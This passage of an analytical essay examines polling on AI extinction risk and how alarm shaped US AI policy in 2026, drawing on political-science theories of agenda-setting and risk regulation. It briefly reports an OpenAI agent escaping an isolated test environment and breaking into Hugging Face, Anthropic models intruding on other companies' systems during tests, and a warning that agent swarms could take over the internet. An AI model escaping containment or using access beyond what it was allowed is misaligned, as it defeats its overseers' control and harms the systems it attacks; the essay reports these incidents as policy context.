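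A rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for a slowdown and 0.59 in support for bans. On the original scales, someone about 1.6 points more worried was roughly one point more favourable to a ban, which is a strong relationship by the standards of opinion research. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation in support it explained from 20 to 46 percent for bans and from 28 to 46 percent for a slowdown.

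Trust mattered less, and its effects depended on who or what people trusted. People who trusted AI systems supported both measures less, while those who trusted government supported them more. Trust in AI companies was associated with less support for a slowdown, but it no longer predicted views on bans once the model included perceived risk. The government result calls for some caution because trust in government was almost uncorrelated with support for either policy until the model controlled for other kinds of trust.

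Bullock and colleagues say they could not test cause and effect. Fear may lead people to want a ban. But someone who already dislikes technology companies might both want to restrain them and readily agree that their products are dangerous. Someone who favours a ban for another reason, such as losing work to AI, might adopt the risk argument to support it. All three would produce a correlation between fear and support for bans, but only the first would mean that frightening people makes them want bans.

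Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, built a Bayesian network from a German telephone survey of 1,506 people conducted in June 2023. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that help to predict one another. Each variable's probabilities depend only on the variables whose arrows point to it, and multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of any full set of answers. The researchers could then use the network to estimate how much of the variation in one answer was attributable to another.

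In this survey, fear that AI would become uncontrollable accounted for 87.7 percent of the variation in whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough. It accounted for only 0.4 percent of the variation in whether they wanted legal requirements for AI at all, probably mainly because 90 percent wanted them, which left little variation to explain.

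The 87.7 percent makes the link seem tighter than it is in the answers. Even among Germans who strongly feared uncontrollable AI, 48 percent said the EU rules were not strict enough and 35 percent found them appropriate. The arrows also don't establish the direction of cause. Cremaschi and colleagues decided in advance that politics and demographics could influence attitudes but not the reverse, and data of this kind often fit an arrow equally well in either direction. The link also appears in reverse, with 60 percent of people who thought the rules too weak strongly fearing loss of control of AI, compared with 29 percent of those who thought the rules appropriate. Someone may want strict rules because she fears AI, or fear AI because she thinks nobody is regulating it properly.

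### Why a month of alarm barely moved belief

September 2026 was something like a natural test of whether warnings change public opinion. After the Anthropic resignation and the company heads' calls for a slower pace, the risk of extinction filled the news for weeks. Reuters/Ipsos polled 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, in a survey that ended on 5 October. Of the registered voters, 62 percent said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes this as roughly the same share as in August 2025.

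In an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, but this change was no larger than the poll's margin of error.

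The polls did register a change on another question. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the share of voters who opposed letting AI choose targets for military strikes rose from 49 to 57 percent. Each survey had a margin of error of about 2 points, so the polls could have missed a shift of 2 or 3 points on the extinction question, but probably not one of 8.

One likely reason opinion did not move is that most people who were going to accept the idea already had. In May 2023, about two weeks before the open letter on extinction, 61 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, as Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported. The question was not identical, but the two figures are close, which suggests that belief settled early. By 2026 the people still unconvinced had heard the warning many times and rejected it, and the Harvard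 results suggest that hearing it again has less effect. This would also explain why headlines can raise concern in an experiment while a month of similar headlines leaves the national figure unchanged.

The question may also miss changes in opinion. It was about whether AI *could* endanger humankind, so a voter who put the chance at 5 percent in August 2025 and 30 percent in October 2026 could say yes both times. The warnings may have made existing believers more certain, or made them care more, without increasing their number. A question about voters' top two issues, like Jain's, would be a better test of whether they care more than any question about extinction.

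The comparison also covers fourteen months, so belief could have fallen during the spring of 2026 and recovered in September. Another series makes this less likely, though its question is about everyday life. The share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55 percent, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put it at 53 percent in late September. Opinion had worsened before the loudest warnings, during a year in which people were using AI more and worrying about their jobs, and it did not worsen further when the warnings came.

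Demand for regulation was not new either. In August 2025, 68 percent of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that ended in March, 65 percent said the government had done too little. The October poll found that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans favoured stricter regulation. It also found that 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, 22 points more than saw it as a risk to humankind. Many people who want rules may therefore want them to protect jobs.

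### What people say yes to

How many people appear worried about AI depends heavily on the question. In Jain's poll, 27 percent thought extinction *likely*. In September, 73 percent told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat *concerned* that future AI could threaten human survival. The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 62 percent lies between them because "could" is a weaker claim than "likely", and people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider improbable. A campaigner and a sceptic could each quote one of these figures accurately and give very different impressions of public opinion.

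Support for a pause varies in the same way. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48 percent supported pausing AI development, 31 percent supported continuing it and 22 percent didn't know. In the same poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 15 percent of respondents saw such a risk but did not choose a pause.

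Each option in the poll combined a policy with a reason for it. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the poll, reports that the first option was to pause further development to reduce the risks, because AI was already advanced enough. The second was to continue work on more powerful models because they would bring humanity major benefits. Someone content with today's chatbots could choose the pause without being afraid. Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and support for a pause in the six countries ranged only from 45 to 51 percent.

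A week earlier, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress had published a much higher figure. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent supported the proposal, including 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans, and 25 percent opposed it. The results came out one day after the Anthropic resignation, so the alarm that followed the resignation can't explain them.

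The difference between 68 and 48 percent probably comes more from the questions than from people changing their minds. Data for Progress combined two measures in one proposal, so a voter who cared only about banning superintelligence had to accept the pause as well. It also asked only whether voters supported the proposal, without offering an alternative, whereas Politico's respondents had to give up the promised benefits to choose a pause. One poll sampled likely voters and the other all adults.

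*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours safety regulation, shows most clearly how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. It describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, in which respondents chose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21.

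| Poll (2026) | What respondents chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% to 66% |
| Data for Progress, early September | Support or oppose a pause together with a ban on superintelligence | 68% to 25% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for the benefits | 48% to 31% |
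| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Slowing AI down is a good thing, or a bad thing | 55% to 13% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

The AI Policy Institute found a smaller effect of the same kind with data centres. A local ban had 57 percent support when the alternative was a data centre with no rules for its AI, and 38 percent when the alternative came with safety requirements and protections for workers. The institute concludes that support for prohibition is mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. That fits the numbers, but the wording also favoured the institute's preferred option. It described the standards as preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, and "no regulation" as putting all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Mentioning higher prices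 or slower medical research might have reduced the 66 percent.

Sponsors can influence a poll in this way without falsifying anything, because they decide which options to offer, what to say in favour of each and which results to put in the headline. The effect is weaker on simple questions of belief. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI rules, polled Iowa, Michigan and Ohio in October. Between 60 and 65 percent agreed that AI could eventually put humanity's survival at risk, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). That is close to the 62 percent in the national Reuters/Ipsos poll, which no campaign group sponsored.

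Polls can more easily overstate support for policies because most people have never had to choose among them. Agreeing in an interview has no consequences, and respondents who have not thought about licensing or audits will assume the pollster's list covers every option. The lesson of the June survey for legislators is that voters who are afraid of AI will mostly accept standards if someone offers them, but if moderate bills fail and the only choices left are a ban or nothing, the ban may well be more popular.

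## How public alarm reaches legislatures: the autumn of 2026

What legislators offer voters determines whether they ever have to choose between a ban and no regulation, and legislators can deal with only a few subjects at a time. Political scientists have several explanations for how a subject gets legislators' attention and what happens to it afterwards. The second half of 2026 is a good test of these explanations because the warnings about AI were loud, an election followed within weeks, and the order of events is clear.

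### Four accounts of how concern becomes policy

John Kingdon based his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* on nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in Washington. He described three processes, or streams, that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, perhaps because a statistic worsens or an accident happens. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. A new law becomes likely when someone attaches a ready proposal to a pressing problem at a moment when political conditions are favourable. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window and thought most close quickly.

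He also found that presidents and members of Congress had the most influence over which subjects the government took up, while less visible people, such as staff and academics, had the most influence over the options considered. If AI works the same way, alarm can lead legislators to take up the subject without determining what they do about it, and they will mostly choose among existing drafts.

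The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about public attention. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), he described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups know about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that the country can solve the problem. They gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot of money or require sacrifices from those who benefit from the status quo. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged and others get bored, until the issue receives only occasional attention. The agencies that governments create while interest is high usually remain after it declines.

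Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly and many people benefited from its causes. The risk of extinction from AI meets both conditions, since nobody has suffered from it yet and many people like using chatbots. Legislators would then have perhaps a few months to act. Downs added that the cycle applies to problems that are not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. AI may be an exception, because companies keep releasing models that do surprising things.

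Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about the events that start such alarms, which he called "focusing events". He defined these narrowly as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm could follow, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events had the most effect where organised groups were ready to use them. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the next year. By this account, an AI accident should move legislators more than a statement of opinion does, provided that someone has already prepared a bill.

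Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model comes from a 1995 article on American opinion about public spending. It has a simple equation:

relative preference = preferred policy − actual policy

Pollsters usually ask whether the government should do more or less, which measures the relative preference. People may answer "more" because they want a lot of regulation or because they have very little now. Suppose that 0 means no rules for AI, 10 means a complete ban, and the average voter wants a 6.

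| Situation | Preferred policy | Actual policy | Relative preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| A warning makes voters want stricter rules | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| The government repeals a rule and voters' views stay the same | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| The government passes a moderate law | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| The government passes something close to a ban | 6 | 9 | −3 |

The warning and the repeal have the same effect on the poll, so rising demand for regulation doesn't prove that a warning persuaded anyone. American policy had already moved toward lighter regulation before 2026. President Trump revoked his predecessor's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025 (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

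The last row is relevant to the fear of a crackdown. If a government went much further than voters wanted, they would begin to ask for less, and politicians would have a reason to retreat. But this correction happens only if voters notice the rule and an ordinary vote can undo it. Wlezien studied budgets, which legislators revisit every year, but a permanent ban would be much harder to correct.

### From an accident to a resignation

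On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an unidentified intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruder was one of its own AI agents, which had escaped from an isolated test environment during a security evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, as Lau, Frame and colleagues recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner.

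Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill on testing frontier models on the same day as OpenAI's announcement. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Warner's staff probably already had a draft and timed its release to the news, even though the sequence looks like a textbook focusing event. They can hardly have written a bill in one morning, or even in the five days since Hugging Face's disclosure.

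The White House had also started before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so the admission did not prompt its efforts. Lau and colleagues cite a Financial Times report of 1 July that the White House was in advanced talks with companies about voluntary standards, which followed from an executive order in June. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator.

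Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He wrote in a thread on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The thread, which Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes at length, drew nearly 76 million views within hours.

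*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was the colleague who put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, though he also said that current models posed a relatively low risk and that he was concerned about future systems able to improve themselves. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior people at AI companies tend to worry more. These replies are good evidence that Coxon had described some of his colleagues' beliefs fairly.

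Members of both parties responded the next day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the thread "highly concerning" and recalled Elon Musk telling him the year before that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20 percent. Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing the Kill Switch bill, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it was past time for Congress to do its job. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) collects these reactions.

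Lieu's joke described the situation quite accurately. He had introduced his bill seven weeks earlier and was using the resignation as one more argument for it. Cruz had heard a similar number from a more famous person a year before, and Congress had passed nothing as a result. The accidents may have influenced some members more than the resignation did. When ten House members from both parties urged their leaders that month to speed up pending AI bills, they cited the agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

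On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in force. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office said recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made the bill necessary. The launch came two weeks after Coxon resigned, so his warning may have influenced its timing and won it support. But he can hardly have given the sponsors the idea, since the Data for Progress poll that asked voters about their proposal came out the day after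 he resigned.

The clearest sign that the alarm had gained politicians' attention was that possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried out AI proposals in the weeks before the Sanders-Casar launch. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced a plan the day before the launch. By late September, these politicians evidently expected that talking about AI would get them attention.

### A call to slow down, and the president's answer

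On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, which troubled him because a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he thought a more capable group with the same motives could have caused a catastrophe.

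His most alarming claim was that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called this a worry and attached no probability to it. People can check the claim by September 2027, but an uneventful year would not refute him, because he was asking companies and governments to take precautions against such a takeover.

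Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers would not have known how to use the time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, current models show the faults that matter, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

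Amodei's plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and he wanted governments to require other companies to do the same. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, so his proposal was much milder than the Sanders-Casar bill.

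Garekar reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and that Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Altman told Fortune that he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. This is some evidence of sincerity, since the delay would disadvantage his company, but companies can also postpone a sale for other reasons.

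Trump rejected the idea within a day, calling the warnings exaggerated, blaming unnamed "negative forces" for them and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the executives to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports all three responses. On 14 September Trump called the concerns "a hoax".

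Sacks had a point about Amodei's first step, which Anthropic could take on its own and did. His argument is weaker against the other steps because his advice doesn't address the problem of coordination between companies. A company that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful rival, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

The president's position seemed to harden. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he appeared not to know the word's technical meaning. He had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", saying that "artificial" made it sound fake.

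A week later, on 29 September, Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The one-page accord asks each company to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee these measures. It has no legal force, but it leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, in remarks quoted by Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

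The Trump administration had chosen a voluntary approach before Coxon or Amodei published anything, and it kept to that approach afterwards. Its officials had been discussing voluntary standards since at least the beginning of July, and by 27 July they had sent companies a draft. The month of alarm may explain why Trump, who had earlier spoken of a hoax, held a public ceremony, and perhaps why the accord mentions outside auditors, who resemble Amodei's evaluators.

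The federal government's most forceful action against an AI company that year also came before the alarm. In June it used export controls to block two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their security guardrails. The widespread fear in September led only to a page of promises.

### How far the election was about AI

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In the NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House, including 23 percent who called them crucial. That seems to be strong evidence that AI helped decide the result.

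But voters could give this rating to as many issues as they liked. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) notes that AI and data centres came last of the five issues in the poll, behind corruption at 90 percent and the cost of living at 89 percent. So at most 11 percent of voters can have rated AI as important but not the cost of living. AI did much worse when people had to choose. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1 percent of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that the subject ranked tenth of eleven in a Gallup poll. The Cato Institute favours light regulation and has a reason to play the issue down, but the figures come from other organisations' polls.

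The day after the midterm elections, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI policy publication Transformer, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that this was not "the AI election" and that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, is more cautious. It attributes the results to many factors and calls AI a newly prominent issue, on which candidates of both parties had campaigned. Those candidates talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are very different from Coxon's subject.

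The best evidence for a larger effect is an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, which the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In it, 65 percent opposed building data centres in their communities. Of those, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition still predicted a Democratic vote after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had turned against Trump for other reasons may also have turned against an industry he praised, so the survey doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but that they still voted predominantly for Republicans.

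Whatever the effect was, much of it came before the September warnings. The survey was under way before Coxon resigned. In June the president of Utah's Senate lost his Republican primary after championing a huge data centre. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved limits on data centres after neighbours gathered signatures against a plan that had surfaced the previous year. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities, while 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Because the NBC question combined AI with data centres, its 56 percent figure does not separate people worried about a water supply from people worried about human extinction.

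Politicians may act on a different account of the election. In October Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, predicted that if certain candidates won, "everybody else in the political business" would conclude that the revolt against AI was real. He gave as examples Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Governor Greg Abbott's opponent in Texas (Broadband Breakfast, *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI*, 2026). Both won, and Abbott lost even though he had frozen new grid connections for data centres in August.

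Democrats quickly drew the conclusion Levin expected. Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party could not wait until 2028 to act. Winning politicians often claim a mandate, and the exit poll only weakly supports this one. But if enough members of Congress believe that voters punished politicians friendly to AI, they will act much as they would if it were true.

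### December 2026

By the start of December, Congress had enacted none of the bills its members had promoted since July. The new Congress meets in January, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than they have. Jones Walker, another law firm, therefore expects in *AI After The Midterms* (2026) that Congress will investigate, fund and delay more than it legislates.

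Investigations will come first because they don't need anyone's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Democrats agree that they want guardrails but disagree about licensing, liability, taxes and who should be in charge. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees, Lau and colleagues report. Trahan is considering whether to go ahead with a revised frontier-model bill without her Republican co-author, which might help her in the House but hurt her in the Senate.

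There are also signs of cooperation. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Hashim predicted that a bill on frontier models would pass in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives legislators more detail to work with. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and broader control of the pace of progress. He reported that outside evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic, and he still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He also welcomed White House steps to set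 up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest measure but a notable one from a president who had just dismissed the danger. British MPs had tabled their amendment with ControlAI's help in March, well before the American alarm.

### Which account fits

Kingdon's account fits these months best. Warner, Lieu and Moran introduced their bills before the loudest warnings, and Lieu then used Coxon's resignation to promote his. The political opening came from an election decided mostly by prices and corruption. Kingdon's account also explains why the result was so mild while Republicans held Congress and the White House, since neither the problem nor the stock of proposals was enough without a change in politics. Its weakness is that it is very flexible, because almost any law, or the absence of one, can be explained in hindsight by whether the three streams met.

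Birkland makes riskier predictions, and the July events partly support them. The intrusion led to bills within a week, and it influenced the arguments of Sanders, Amodei and the ten House members more than the resignation did. But it hurt nobody and led to no statute. The thermostatic model explains why most voters still wanted stricter rules in October, when binding policy had hardly changed, but it explains little about timing.

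It is too early to rule out Downs's cycle. In a column summarised by Newsroom America, the commentator Casey Newton warned Democrats about the precedent of social media, where years of alarm after 2016 produced no meaningful regulation from Congress and left the subject to judges and juries. Congress could fail to regulate AI too if its new members spend 2027 on hearings and disputes over committees. Voters might keep telling pollsters that they want stricter rules while caring less and less whether they get them, which would be consistent with both the thermostatic model and Downs's cycle.

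A serious accident would change this. WilmerHale suggests that a high-profile cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation and give lawmakers more room for "dramatic or sweeping" measures. If Kingdon is right, lawmakers would then turn to bills they had already drafted. One of these would be the Sanders-Casar bill, which was unlikely to pass in the old Congress. Its chances would depend a good deal on whether Congress had already agreed on something more moderate.

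## When fear has produced harsh rules in other technologies

In the twentieth century, people grew afraid of nuclear power, buried chemicals, modified crops and genetic engineering. The rules that followed ranged from ones that nearly halted a technology to laboratory guidelines that officials began to loosen within three years. Scholars of risk have proposed several reasons why alarm might push governments towards harsher rules.

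### Why frightened people might prefer a ban

In an availability cascade, talk about a risk makes it seem likelier, which leads people to talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the finding that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, such as a vivid accident. People who know little about the danger then take their neighbours' worry as evidence of it. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Each expression of worry makes the danger easier to recall. Activists, companies and politicians can start a cascade on purpose by choosing which cases to publicise.

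Kuran and Sunstein build on a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which a small change in one person's behavior can decide whether such a process spreads. In a hypothetical town of 100 residents, each person will call the local water dangerous once enough others have. The first resident needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. Once the first resident speaks, all 100 soon join in. But if the second resident needs two others instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. The water is the same in both cases, so an official may learn very little about the size of a hazard from the size of the outcry.

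Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal in New York State, where the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. A neighbourhood later grew up around the site, and the canal overflowed in 1976. Early in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed low levels of carcinogens in basements but did not consider them threatening. That summer a resident, Lois Gibbs, began organising her neighbours. In August the state declared a health emergency and President Carter declared another. New York's governor, who faced a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In May 1980 the press reported a leaked study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Scientists later discredited the study.

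Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion for cleaning up waste sites over five years. By 1994, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. The law could make companies pay for dumping that had been legal at the time, a heavy burden by most standards. But the EPA had begun drafting a law before the news coverage of 1978, so the idea did not come from public alarm.

A cascade can also spread a true belief. Kuran and Sunstein include the American civil rights movement among their examples, and they accept that such campaigns often overcome public apathy about serious problems. People who call an alarm a cascade have usually decided that the danger was small, and others may disagree. For example, Hansen and Tickner classify Love Canal as a real risk in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency. The theory also fits AI poorly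 so far, since the alarm of September 2026 hardly changed public belief and social pressure to agree is weaker when the president calls the danger a hoax.

Probability neglect is a different error. People in a cascade overestimate how likely a harm is, whereas people who neglect probability concentrate on how bad the harm would be and hardly consider its likelihood. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a short, painful electric shock. These were the median answers:

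| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance was 99 times as high, people offered 18 times as much to avoid the loss but less than 1.5 times as much to avoid the shock. Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Making the risk ten times as high raised the average offer by 173 percent when the question only mentioned cancer, and by 81 percent when it described the cancer as gruesome and painful. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that emotion had an effect.

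A related finding explains why frightened people might want a ban in particular. They value eliminating a risk far more than reducing it by the same amount, so a cut from 1 percent to zero appeals to them more than a cut from 4 percent to 3. A ban seems to eliminate the risk completely, and no audit can guarantee that.

Some psychologists, notably Paul Slovic, reply that the public is not mistaken. Experts count deaths, while ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly shared. Sunstein accepts that people hold these values but thinks they explain only part of the disagreement, since it is not fully rational to treat a 1 percent chance of a harm almost like a 99 percent chance. More important for AI, he concedes that when nobody can assign a probability, people may do well to focus on the worst case. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can give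 a sound probability of extinction from AI, voters who ignore the probability are not obviously irrational.

Probability neglect can also make people too relaxed. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt, though the risk adds up over a lifetime of driving. And people who fear a technology don't always choose a ban when safety standards are an option, as the AI Policy Institute's June poll found.

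Officials have their own reason to be strict, which is to avoid blame. Journalists can find people injured by a product that a regulator approved, but people who would have been helped by a delayed product rarely know it. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. She deserved it, but officials are seldom honored for approving a good drug a year early. The economists Viscusi and Gayer give other examples of policies that reflect officials' psychological and political biases.

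But fear of blame can also make officials do nothing. Hansen and Tickner cite work by David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden on why agencies often prefer not to acknowledge a hazard. Once an agency does, the public expects it to act and may ask why it didn't act sooner. The remedy also often conflicts with economic interests, and the industry may accuse the agency of creating hysteria. If officials are trying to avoid blame, we should therefore expect them to stay silent about a harm before it becomes public and to impose strict rules mainly afterward.

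### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

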